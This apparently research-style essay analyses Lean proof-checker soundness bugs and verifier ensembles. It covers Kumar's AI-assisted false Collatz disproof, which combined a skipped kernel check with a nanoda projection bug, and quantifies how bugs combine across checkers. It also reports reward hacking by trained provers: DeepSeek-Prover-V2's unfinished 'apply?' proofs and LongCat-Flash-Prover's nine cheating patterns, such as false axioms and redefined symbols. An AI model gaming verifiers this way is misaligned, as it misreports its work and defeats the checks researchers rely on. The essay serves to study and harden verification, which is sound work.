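On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository containing a claimed disproof of it. Kumar, a co-author of Candle, a proof checker with its own correctness proof, had produced the disproof with the help of an AI model. The disproof had no gaps and used no axioms, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the kernel bug as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, according to excerpts from their *Postmortem for lean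 kernel soundness bug 14576*. Joachim Breitner suggested improvements before they merged the fix, and they date the repaired version, 4.32.2, to the same day.

The official kernel lacked a check on nested inductive types, a bug that lean4lean had copied. Kumar's proof had an ill-typed expression in the argument that the kernel skipped. Nanoda did check that argument, so the official kernel's bug alone would not have gotten the proof past nanoda.

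The ill-typed expression was a malformed projection. A projection extracts one field from a structure, such as the x-coordinate from a point, and names the type of structure it expects. In this case, the named type didn't match the type of the value. Older versions of nanoda didn't check the name, so they accepted the expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that fault, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug.

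The developers attribute the projection fault to nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena, whose regression test for issue 14576 comes from Kumar's proof, likewise calls the projection "merely the payload" and the unchecked argument the flaw under test. Some security advisories instead attribute the projection fault to the official kernel. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, blames that kernel for the unverified projection name and concludes that re-checking was not sufficient against "this particular implementation flaw". VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* attributes both faults to the official kernel. If the advisories were right, the two kernels would have shared a bug, and the case would fit de Moura's claim.

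De Moura's claim was therefore wrong as a general rule. An attacker has to get the same submission past every kernel, but can use a different bug for each. In July the false proof passed both kernels, although neither of the two bugs was present in both. So even if a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, as a remark in Hindustan Times in November said, a false proof can still pass both.

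It is not known how the AI model came to combine the bugs. According to the post-mortem, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner hypothesized that the two discoveries came so close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. In support of this, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean had released a fix for it three days before Kumar published. A commenter on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), a post in which two formal-methods specialists bet on whether a false Lean proof will survive expert scrutiny, instead claims that Kumar found the bug himself and used it "cheekily" to launch his company. This claim is unconfirmed.

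These accounts differ in how much the model had to discover. If it had read the nanoda report, it only needed to find one new bug and a way to combine the two. Otherwise, it or Kumar had to find both bugs. In either case, the combination seems unlikely to be luck because, according to the post-mortem, the proof was built so that the old nanoda accepts the expression that the official kernel never inspects.

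### Why the two bugs fitted together

Knowing one bug in each of two checkers is not usually enough to fool both, because a checker accepts a submission only if it accepts every part. If a submission $y$ has parts $p_1, \dots, p_m$, an ensemble of $n$ checkers accepts it when

$$\text{accept}(y) = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \bigwedge_{j=1}^{m} a_i(p_j)$$

is true, where $a_i(p_j)$ means that checker $i$ accepts part $j$ and $\bigwedge$ means "and". Suppose part $a$ exploits a bug in the official kernel and part $b$ exploits a bug in nanoda. In a file that contains both, nanoda rejects $a$ and the official kernel rejects $b$. Either part alone would have fooled one checker, but together they fool neither.

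The Collatz proof avoided this by using both bugs in the same place. A similar trick would fool two auditors, Anna and Ben, if Anna recognizes every forged invoice but never opens the appendices, and Ben reads everything but can't recognize one kind of forgery. Anna would find a forged invoice of that kind in the main accounts, but in an appendix it would get past both of them. A second forgery elsewhere would only give them another chance to catch the fraud.

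Let $C[t]$ be a declaration with the expression $t$ in a fixed place. The official kernel accepted $C[t]$ without checking $t$. The old nanoda checked $t$ but wrongly accepted an ill-typed expression $t_0$. Both therefore accepted $C[t_0]$.

The attacker still needs the rest of the proof to lead from the declaration $C[t_0]$ to `False` by steps that both checkers accept. In the Collatz case, the malformed projection made it possible to build a type from which the contradiction followed. Many ill-typed expressions could probably appear in the unchecked argument without helping to prove `False`.

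A skipped check weakens an ensemble more than the number of checkers suggests. Let $W_i$ be the set of ill-typed expressions that checker $i$ wrongly accepts. If only checker 1 skips the place in $C$, an attacker needs an expression

$$t \in W_2 \cap W_3 \cap \dots \cap W_n$$

that also leads to a contradiction. Checker 1 has dropped out of the condition, so against this kind of proof an ensemble of $n$ checkers is only as strong as the other $n-1$. If several checkers skip the same place, they all drop out. An ensemble of the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda would have had three members in July, but only nanoda would have examined the argument that mattered.

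### Which bugs combine

Some bugs cause a skipped check, where the checker never examines some part of the submission, and others cause a wrong acceptance, where it examines the part but reaches the wrong verdict.

| Fault in checker A | Fault in checker B | Can one proof exploit both? |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a place | Wrongly accepts an expression that fits there | Yes, if the result leads to a contradiction |
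| Skips a place | Skips a different place | Sometimes, if B's place can lie inside an expression that fits in A's |
| Wrongly accepts one kind of expression | Wrongly accepts another kind | Only if some expression is wrong in a way that both misjudge |

The Collatz proof belongs in the first row. The Lean release notes suggest that it was not a one-off, since "by the nature of this bug" one can write proofs that also exploit unrelated bugs in an external checker. Any bug in nanoda that let through a suitable ill-typed expression might have worked as well as the projection bug.

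Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-prop"* involves a different skipped check. A checker can infer an expression's type by assuming that its parts are valid, or it can check the expression, which includes verifying the parts. Inferring is quicker, but it is safe only if the parts have already been checked. In this test, the submission puts a proof of `True` in a wrapper that is supposed to hold a proof of `False`. A checker that only infers the wrapper's type accepts the contents as a proof of `False` when the submission extracts them.

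If nanoda had had this fault instead of the projection bug, an attacker could have used the argument that the official kernel never examined to hold the expression that takes "a proof of `False`" out of the wrapper. Both kernels would have accepted it there. This is the case in the second row of the table, where one skipped place is inside another. The attacker would still have needed a way to get from there to a contradiction in the official kernel.

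How easily bugs can be combined also depends on what an attacker can put in the part a checker leaves unchecked. When nanoda compared imported rules for inductive types with themselves, its check could never fail, but an attacker could only put a rule there. The official kernel derives these rules itself, so a combined exploit would also have needed an error in how it handles the same rule. The argument that the official kernel left unchecked could hold a much wider range of expressions, so an attacker had more possible bugs in nanoda to choose from.

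Bugs that make checkers accept invalid proofs are harder to combine. The large-number bug of 2022 let the official kernel accept a false equation. A version of nanoda with the projection bug would still have rejected that equation if its own arithmetic was correct, and the official kernel would have rejected a malformed projection wherever it checked one. Nesting one expression inside the other wouldn't get the proof past both checkers, because each would check the whole expression.

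A later test shows how an ensemble has more chances to stop a proof with several suspicious steps. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes a false proof that some kernels reject because it declares a type that is not properly formed. Others accept the type but reject a later step, which extracts data from a proof. If checker A were too lenient about the type and checker B too lenient about the extraction, A would reject the proof at the extraction and B would reject it at the type, so an ensemble of the two would stop it. The proof could pass only a checker with both faults. The official kernel had both, and its developers have since fixed them.

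Skipped checks are therefore the first bugs to look for. They seem most likely where a kernel simplifies or translates an expression before checking it, because the kernel never checks what that step removes. The fix for issue 14576 did not close every such gap. Lean lists a further change in version 4.33.1, which rejects certain malformed uses of a type inside its own declaration. Previously, these uses could go undetected if a simplification erased them or if they appeared in the arguments of a nested type.

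Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He asked whether so much of this machinery needs to be in the kernel, and acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. In systems such as Isabelle and HOL Light, the kernel applies a small set of simple rules, and code outside it uses those rules to construct inductive types. If that code has a mistake, the kernel normally rejects the resulting proof. Lean's kernel handles nested inductive types directly, so a mistake there can make it accept a proof of `False`. Lean's design has advantages, especially for definitions that users want to run as programs, but it creates more places where the kernel can skip a check.

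### What it costs to find two bugs

Suppose it takes a million trials on average to find a usable bug in each of two kernels, where a trial means writing a submission and running a kernel on it. Someone who tries submissions at random and learns only whether both kernels accepted must hit both bugs at once. If the two events are independent, this takes about $10^6 \times 10^6 = 10^{12}$ trials. Someone who can test the kernels separately needs about

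$$c_1 + c_2 + J = 2 \times 10^6 + J$$

trials, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of finding the two bugs and $J$ is the cost of joining them. Even if joining takes ten million trials, the total is 12 million, which is about 80,000 times less than $10^{12}$. The blind search would probably take even longer than $10^{12}$ trials, because a random submission that happened to contain both bugs would usually have them in separate places, where they don't combine.

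On the Arena's test taken from Kumar's proof, the repaired official kernel takes 31 milliseconds and nanoda takes 2. At those speeds, one processor could run both kernels a million times each in about nine hours, but running the official kernel $10^{12}$ times would take about 980 years. A model would also need time to write the submissions, probably much more than the kernels need to check them, which would lengthen both searches.

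The difference can reverse a risk estimate. Suppose a policy writes an honest proof of a hard theorem once in $10^{10}$ attempts. If it writes a shared exploit once in $10^{12}$ attempts, about 1% of the proofs that both kernels accept are exploits. If separate testing lets it write an exploit once in 12 million attempts, the share is about 99.9%, even though the kernels and the theorem are the same.

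The additive formula applies only if the checkers can be run separately. Anyone can do this with Lean's kernels, since they are public. A policy that gets only the joint verdict in training cannot, but it can skip part of the search if it starts with information about a bug. If the model in the Collatz case had seen the nanoda report, $c_2$ was close to zero, and the total effort was roughly that of finding the official kernel's bug and combining the two. A policy that starts with information about an unfixed bug in each kernel only has to combine them.

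The attack also requires every checker to have a bug. If the correctness guarantees of con-leche and con-ron hold for the programs as they run, no proof that breaches the logic will get past them, even if the search targets each checker separately. Checking an inert export does not replace such a guarantee. It would not have stopped Kumar's exploit, because the exported proof itself contained the malformed declaration.

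Both bugs also have to be unfixed at the same time. If an attacker finds a bug in one checker and then works on the other for six months, the developers may have fixed the first bug by then. In that case, the attack takes more work than the formula suggests, because the attacker has to find another bug in the first checker.

Finally, the bugs must be of kinds that combine, and many pairs won't. Suppose an attacker has found $m_1$ bugs in one checker and $m_2$ in another, and that a fraction $q$ of all pairs can be joined. The expected number of usable pairs is

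$$m_1\, m_2\, q.$$

With ten bugs in each checker and $q = 1\%$, the expected number of usable pairs is 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63% if the pairs are independent. Finding the twenty bugs would take 20 million trials, still 50,000 times fewer than the blind search. But a mature kernel may not have ten undiscovered bugs. With two in each checker, the chance of a usable pair falls to about 4%, and more computing time won't raise it.

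A third checker makes bugs harder to combine. If it also has ten bugs, there are 1,000 combinations of one bug from each checker. All three checkers must accept every part of the proof, so suppose that only one combination in 10,000 works. The chance that at least one combination works is then about 10%, down from 63% with two checkers, while finding the bugs takes 30 million trials instead of 20 million. These fractions are invented, but the example suggests that an extra checker protects the ensemble mainly by making bugs harder to combine, and much less by lengthening the search.

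Thomas, a Lean metaprogrammer at the Mathlib Initiative and one of the two people betting in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, mentions the hope that enough different kernels will make it intractable for even a much stronger AI to get past all of them. This is plausible if the kernels check different things in different ways. It would not work if many of them left the same part of a proof unchecked, because a proof could exploit that gap to get past all of those kernels without combining a separate bug for each.

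### Weighing the Collatz case

Kumar's disproof shows that by July 2026 one person working with a model could produce a combined exploit. Nobody has reported that a policy produced it while training for acceptance, so it doesn't show how often training would find such an exploit. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening."

The case is also evidence for re-checking. The version of nanoda current on 25 July already had the projection fix and rejected the proof. Its developer could not have prepared it for this exploit, because nobody had yet reported the bug in the official kernel. On the Arena's page for the test, 15 of the 19 listed checkers reject the proof, but those results are less informative because the checkers' developers have had a chance to see it. The page doesn't show exactly how nanoda fails on the proof today, because the site records every nanoda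 failure as a rejection, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. In an ensemble where every checker must accept, a crash blocks the proof just as a rejection does.

The post-mortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the exploit required two distinct bugs in two programs. That is fair, but if Chen had reported the nanoda bug two weeks later, the newest versions of both kernels would have accepted the disproof on the day it appeared.

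Ordinary use of the official kernel did not reveal the bug, which according to VulnCheck was in every Lean 4 release before 4.32.2. Proofs written in the normal way could not trigger it, because Lean's elaborator checks the argument that the kernel skipped. Only a metaprogram that sent the declaration directly to the kernel could do so. The theorems that people had formalized in Lean 4 by then therefore provided practically no information about this bug. Counting them as successful trials would have made the kernel look safer without testing the part that failed.

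People also had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because most mathematicians expect the Collatz conjecture to be true. A disproof of it invites scrutiny that a proof of a plausible lemma would not. The comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* claims that anyone who reviewed the repository, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it cheated. Thomas thinks that reviewers will easily spot an exploit in a small project. He worries much more about an exploit buried in a hundred million lines of code, which a language model can produce.

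He also describes an automatic test that would have caught this exploit at any size. A program writes each declaration back out as ordinary Lean source and runs the elaborator on it again. The malformed type in Kumar's proof then produces an error before it reaches the kernel. The test takes little compute and works without anyone knowing where the kernel's bug is. But if a developer makes it a condition for acceptance, it becomes one more checker that an attacker can study separately, and the effort of defeating it is added to the effort of defeating the others.

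## What deliberate search and training have found so far

AI models have found exploits both when people asked them to look for bugs and when training rewarded them for getting proofs accepted. Deliberate searches have found many kernel bugs. The known exploits from training have so far all used weaknesses in the software around the kernel, which are easier to find.

### Stérin's search for proofs of False

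In March 2026 Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for ways to prove `False`. In about 72 hours, with hints from experts, the model found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq (formerly Coq), an older proof assistant whose logic resembles Lean's. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

These counts don't rank the checkers by reliability, because the hints were uneven. Suppose two checkers have four bugs each, and a model finds each bug with probability 50% if an expert has pointed it to the right part of the code, and 5% otherwise. If the model gets hints for only one checker, it will find two bugs there on average, but 81% of the time it will find none in the other. A fair comparison would give the model the same time and the same kind of help with every checker.

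The official kernel's clean result also did not mean it had no bugs. The fault with nested inductive types had been in every Lean 4 release, so it was there in March, and the model missed it. The faulty cache of established equalities was probably there too, since version 4.28.0 already had it.

The three proofs against Lean's re-checkers are mildly encouraging for ensembles. If Stérin also ran them on the official kernel, the kernel must have rejected all three, because its own count is zero. An ensemble that included the official kernel would then have stopped them. If the bug in lean4lean was not in the official kernel, it also shows that a port can add its own faults to the ones it copies.

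### Which kernel bugs survive export

Comparator and the re-checkers work from a text file that lean4export writes. Some exploits stop working after the export because they depend on something in the computer's memory that the text file can't represent.

Hanson (2026) worked out an exploit himself and described it in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. A metaprogram put a malformed number into memory and passed it to the kernel. The kernel's special code for large numbers then confirmed two contradictory comparisons, which Hanson used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof got past lean4checker, which replays compiled files through the kernel, and SafeVerify, a tool that GasStationManager maintains for comparing a submission with a reference file. Comparator rejected it because the exporter printed the malformed number as an ordinary one, so the comparisons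 no longer held.

GasStationManager changed SafeVerify within six hours to catch this exploit. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, thought the numbers were irrelevant because any checker that loads Lean's compiled files lets an attacker place arbitrary data in its memory. He thought the only consistent defence was not to load those files. He explained that the kernel is designed for well-meaning users, so it takes shortcuts for speed.

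The bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol is similar in this respect. It concerned free variables, placeholders that the kernel creates while it works inside a function. A finished declaration should not contain any. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs. Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 play down the bug because a malicious metaprogram that shares a process with the kernel already has "blunter" ways to get a bad proof accepted. This is a fair point for people who use Comparator, but it should not reassure a developer whose training environment compiles a submission and takes the verdict from the same process, since the blunter ways would work there too.

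Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and indicates whether six of them affect Comparator. Two of the twelve had already appeared in versions 4.32.1 and 4.32.2. Judging by their numbers, the other ten all date from after the Collatz report of 28 July, so Lean's developers seem to have reviewed much of the kernel in the following two weeks.

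| Kind of fault | Changes | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug that affects Comparator | 2 | The unchecked argument in nested inductive types; universe levels that may turn out to be `Prop` |
| Soundness bug that doesn't affect Comparator | 3 | Free variables in opaque declarations; the module system; names that clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types |
| Possible soundness bug that doesn't affect Comparator | 1 | Further checks for free variables |
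| No known soundness bug | 6 | Extra checks on nested types, projections, levels and internal data |

The bug with universe levels was new. Lean sorts its types into levels, with `Prop` at the bottom, and a user can write a level as a formula. The kernel didn't recognize that some of these formulas may simplify to `Prop`, so it could treat a proposition as ordinary data, much as in the bug it shared with nanoda.

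As far as the Lean Language Reference indicates, Nanoda had neither of the two bugs that survive export. The nested-type bug did get past an old version of Nanoda in the Collatz disproof, but only in combination with another fault. A re-checker would therefore have helped against two of the five confirmed soundness bugs in the list, and exporting the proof would have been enough against the other three.

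After two weeks of concentrated review by the people who know the kernel best, version 4.33.0 still had at least two bugs that gave ways to prove `False`. One was the fault in the cache of equalities, which made the kernel generate a faulty induction rule for one carefully built type. Exporting the proof doesn't help, because the affected kernels derive the same faulty rule again when they read the file, according to Lean's notes on the test. Nanoda and lean4lean reject the proof. The other was the proposition bug, which also got past nanoda, the usual re-checker, because nanoda shared it.

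Both the cache exploit and the Collatz disproof use hash collisions. A hash is a short number that a program computes from an expression to compare expressions quickly, and two different expressions occasionally have the same hash. In January, Böving was "almost willing to bet" that somebody could fool the kernel with an expression carrying a forged hash. The summer's exploits instead used real collisions, which still work after export because the checker recomputes the same hashes.

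### The apply? bug and DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The best-known exploit from a trained prover involved `apply?`, a Lean tactic that searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. When `apply?` can't finish the proof, it leaves a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean is supposed to warn the user. In versions before 4.20.0, a mismatch of universe levels could suppress the warning, so the theorem looked proved although the kernel had not accepted a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such "proofs" among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and two were for problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition.

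*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* later measured how often the smallest DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, does this. It tested the model on 659 PutnamBench problems, both by sampling whole proofs and with the paper's tree search, which breaks a problem into subgoals. It then used Lean to print the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Any proof that depends on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, is unfinished.

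| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | Unfinished proofs | Problems solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With whole proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts produced one more real solution and four more fake ones, raising the share of fakes from 31% to 44%. This would be expected if easy problems yield real proofs early and further sampling mostly adds exploits on the hard ones. The numbers are small and come from a single run, so the increase could be partly luck. The paper does not attribute the higher counts under tree search to the search method.

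The exploit was less general than a proof of `False` would be. It typically combined `apply?` with lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. On 200 physics problems, the model produced something like it for only one, and none of those attempts compiled. The search method's developers suggest that the model doesn't know physics formalizations well enough to set up the exploit. An exploit that works only on some problems spreads through a training set more slowly than one that works anywhere.

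Training on acceptance does not always lead to this exploit. The same audit found no unfinished proofs among the successes of two comparable provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a small version of Kimina-Prover. The audit examined DeepSeek's finished model, so it did not trace how the model learned the exploit. Most likely, the trick compiled a few times during training and was rewarded, but nobody outside DeepSeek has shown when that happened or how quickly the trick spread.

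### LongCat-Flash-Prover's jump at step 80

LongCat-Flash-Prover is better evidence on training, because its developers at the Chinese company Meituan saw the cheating develop during the run. Their original reward required only that a submission compile and keep the theorem's wording, so the policy could change anything else in the file. Around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems rose sharply, and the team investigated.

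They found nine ways to cheat. Some submissions made the compiler stop before it reached the theorem. Others assumed a false axiom, or added a contradictory premise as a global variable. One trick redefined a concept that the theorem uses, and another gave a familiar symbol a new local meaning. Rute had publicly used that last trick in May 2025 to "prove" that 1 + 0 = 0. The published account doesn't establish whether the policy learned it from its training text or found it by trial.

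*LongCat-Flash-Prover* built a parser that inspects everything around the theorem, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. It then used 1,024 training problems to compare the policy that had kept cheating with the one trained on the repaired reward.

| Submissions that pass | Step 100, original reward | Step 96, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
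| Compiles and keeps the theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the new parser | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Of the cheating policy's 999 accepted submissions, 713 (71%) contained something that the parser treats as cheating, although the policy was almost perfect by the original standard. The repaired run was four steps shorter but produced 499 proofs that passed every check, compared with 286 for the cheating run. Cheating had therefore replaced proofs that the policy could have written honestly, as one would expect when it uses the same network parameters for easy and hard theorems.

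The team concluded that the repair effectively suppressed the cheating. That is somewhat generous, because 203 of the repaired policy's 702 submissions (29%) passed the old checks and failed the new one. Some of these may be legitimate proofs that the strict parser rejects for a harmless feature. But the policy had probably begun to learn the tricks by step 80, where the repair run restarted, and sixteen more steps may not have been enough to remove them. The team published no run that restarted from an earlier step, so we can't tell how much the restart point mattered.

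The team's server ran Lean 4.15, which still had the `apply?` bug. If VulnCheck is right that every earlier release had the kernel bug with nested inductive types, Lean 4.15 had that bug too, and its kernel could have accepted a proof of `False` throughout the run. Yet none of the nine patterns uses a kernel bug. The policy did not need one, because it could simply redefine a word. After the repair, the known exploit for the nested-type bug would have been hard to use, because it needs a metaprogram and the parser checks for those.

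### What a second kernel would have stopped

Running nanoda on the exported proofs would have caught few of these exploits, because every correct kernel accepts a proof that follows from a wrong definition or a false axiom.

| Exploit | Second kernel on the exported proof | Comparison with a trusted statement and axiom list |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced theorem, altered definition, new premise or changed symbol | Accepts | Rejects |
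| False axiom | Accepts | Rejects |
| Unfinished proof through `apply?` | Accepts if the file contains `sorryAx` as an axiom; otherwise has no theorem to check | Rejects |
| Compiler stopped before the theorem | Has no theorem to check | Rejects |
| Circular argument marked as unsafe, or custom syntax that hides an error | Should reject, as there is no valid proof | Rejects |

The right-hand column follows from what Comparator compares. It holds only if the trusted statement is correct, since a misstated theorem would pass every check in the table. Five of LongCat's nine patterns are in the first row. One careful comparison of the statement would have removed all five, but adding more kernels would not have removed any of them.

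Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Comparator but give the `apply?` bug as an example of a problem it does not address. This looks too pessimistic. Comparator requires the theorem to be in the exported file and forbids axioms outside the user's list, so it should detect the problem whether the bug leaves no theorem behind or leaves one that depends on `sorryAx`.

The string bug that Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6 fits the same pattern, although it came from a code review rather than training. By Lean's logical definition, extracting one byte of a string at an extremely large position gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The firm had to use `native_decide` to turn that disagreement into a contradiction, which adds an axiom that the compiled result is right. Lean includes this axiom when it prints the axioms a proof uses, so a user who allows only the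 three standard ones would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

No published training run appears to have produced an exploit that defeats several kernels at once. Neither DeepSeek's exploit nor any of LongCat's nine patterns exploited a kernel bug. This is only weak evidence that such exploits are hard to learn, because neither run tested this. LongCat's proofs went to a single Lean server with gaps in the checks around it, and DeepSeek's model could get credit for unfinished proofs. A run that based its reward on several kernels and properly checked the statement and axioms would be much more informative. If it produced no exploit over hundreds of millions of attempts, that would be stronger evidence that such exploits are hard to learn.

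A laboratory might also have seen such an exploit and not published the details. OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, but it is unclear whether all of them came from deliberate searches or some turned up when a model cheated in training. The company could easily settle this by adding a sentence to each bug report on how the model found the bug. Outsiders would learn more about the risk from training that way than from another deliberate search.

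### Whether search makes kernels correct

De Moura draws an optimistic conclusion from all this bug-hunting. A kernel is a small program, and a small program has only finitely many bugs. If developers fix each bug that a search turns up, then more searching drives the kernel toward correctness. A simple model supports him up to a point. Suppose a kernel has $N$ bugs, developers fix each one as soon as somebody finds it, and a search finds bug $i$ at an average rate of $\lambda_i$ per day. After $t$ days, bug $i$ is still there with probability $\exp(-\lambda_i t)$, so the expected rate of new discoveries is

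$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \exp(-\lambda_i t) \;\le\; \frac{N}{2.718\,t}.$$

The bound holds because each term is largest when $\lambda_i = 1/t$, where it equals $1/(2.718\,t)$. Bugs that are much easier to find than this have probably been found by time $t$, and bugs that are much harder seldom turn up. With ten bugs, the expected rate is at most one discovery every 27 days after 100 days of searching, and at most one every 272 days after 1,000 days. Discoveries become rarer over time no matter how the difficulty varies from bug to bug, which counts in de Moura's favour.

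The model assumes that the search stays the same, which the events of 2026 call into question. A stronger AI model can find in a day what an older one would have missed for years. A bug that is found at a rate of once in 10,000 days will probably go unnoticed. If a new AI model raises the rate to once in 100 days, the bug becomes easy to find, and the long period without a discovery was no evidence that it wasn't there. The nested-type bug, for example, lasted until July 2026, nearly three years after Lean 4's first stable release in September 2023. The sudden run of kernel fixes that summer was probably due more to better AI models than to any decline in the quality of Lean's code.

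The model also assumes that nobody adds new bugs. Lean 4's developers introduced some when they added features for speed, and the kernel is still changing. Version 4.33.0, the release with the twelve kernel changes, also introduced a new way to limit how deeply the kernel recurses while checking a proof. That change may be harmless. But if developers introduce one soundness bug every 200 days and each takes 400 days to find, the kernel will have two undiscovered bugs on average, however long the search goes on. To lower that average, they would have to change the kernel less often or find bugs faster.

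Search improves a kernel only if the finder reports the bug, as Hulin and Gopinathan did. A policy that finds a bug during training is rewarded for it and learns to exploit it again, and the kernel stays unfixed until a person notices. De Moura's argument therefore applies to deliberate searches, but it applies to training runs only if somebody examines what the policy submits.

Lean's developers have responded well to reported bugs. The Lean Kernel Arena now runs the nested-type exploit against every checker entered in it, and the fix for the cache of equalities replaced the whole mechanism instead of blocking one exploit. In the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, Lean FRO also promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers. The promise of more checkers suggests that Lean FRO doesn't expect the official kernel to become correct soon.

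Searching for proofs of `False` also can't answer every question about correctness, because Lean has no complete specification. For example, the fix for the nested-type bug does not cover one declaration, and according to the Lean Kernel Arena, it is "not settled" whether a checker should accept it.

The rate at which searches rediscover known bugs would be a better measure of progress than the number of fixes. Suppose two separate searches of the same kernel find ten bugs and eight bugs, with four in common. The second search found four of the first search's ten, or 40%, which suggests that its eight bugs are about 40% of the total. There would then be about 20 bugs, six of which both searches missed. This estimate is probably too low, because both searches will tend to find the same easy bugs, which is the difficulty effect from Eckhardt and Lee's model. De Moura's conclusion would be much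 more convincing if nearly every new report described a known bug, but the release notes from the summer of 2026 mostly describe new ones.

### A bet on the next false proof

Thomas, the Lean metaprogrammer who worries about exploits hidden in enormous proofs, has a bet of $256 with a colleague called Max on whether one will fool the experts. The loser pays a charity that the winner chooses. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year of their announcement:

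- Somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that claims to settle something important.
- The proof passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- It turns out to be flawed, through either a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.

Max has about eight years' experience in formal methods but does not consider himself a Lean expert. His main reason is that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that companies have a strong commercial incentive to train on theorem proving because a program can grade the results. He sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He also thinks that a model that has learned to get past both the kernel and a lab's monitoring could probably fool many people.

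Thomas agrees that models will cheat and that Lean has more soundness bugs to come, but he thinks people who investigate a suspicious proof will probably find the exploit. Lean's metaprograms can inspect a proof at every stage, from the source code to the finished term, and he expects an exploit that gets past one kind of inspection to be caught by another. An attacker also needs certain unusual commands to interfere with Lean, which a reviewer can search for in the text. If a suspicious proof has passed Comparator, reviewers can load the exported file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it without running any of the attacker's code.

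Thomas's case is stronger against exploits of the software than against misstatements. He admits that he says little about errors in the trusted statement, and a wrong definition can contain no unusual commands and behave normally when inspected. Max would win with either kind of flaw, but he seems more likely to win with a misstatement.

They announced the bet after the Collatz disproof, so it runs until at least late July 2027. No proof is known to have won it for Max so far.

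The result will be less informative about checker ensembles than it may appear. Comparator doesn't have to run nanoda, so Max could win with a proof that fools only the official kernel. Thomas wins if nobody exposes a false proof before the year ends, even if there is one that has fooled everyone.

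## What happens when other ensembles are optimized against

Nobody seems to have published a run that trained a prover against several kernels at once, but researchers have trained language models against ensembles of reward models and measured the results. A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to score answers. Developers use it to train chatbots on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as summarizing. Training against a single reward model usually improves the chatbot's answers for a while. Then they get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

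### Five reward models from one starting point

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether an ensemble prevents this. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgement to provide a true score for comparison. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. The five members of each ensemble had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

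They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score is the graded version of requiring every checker to accept, and the argument for it is the same: a bad answer can't get a high score as long as one member scores it correctly.

In the first test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and a program kept the one that the ensemble scored highest. Ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% on the true score, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two methods only reduced overoptimization unless they were combined with a small KL penalty, which eliminated it. That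 penalty was a twentieth of the one that a single reward model needed.

These are large gains for five models that differ only in their seeds. But the experiment couldn't reveal any error that the small reward models shared with the large one, because the large one's score counted as the truth.

### Separate pretraining

All five of those reward models started from the same pretrained network, one already trained on a large body of general text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each network into five reward models for each task, giving 25 per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained network.

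The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they agreed with human preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of sixteen summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Similar accuracy on ordinary data therefore did not show that the models would behave similarly once a program selected answers for their high scores.

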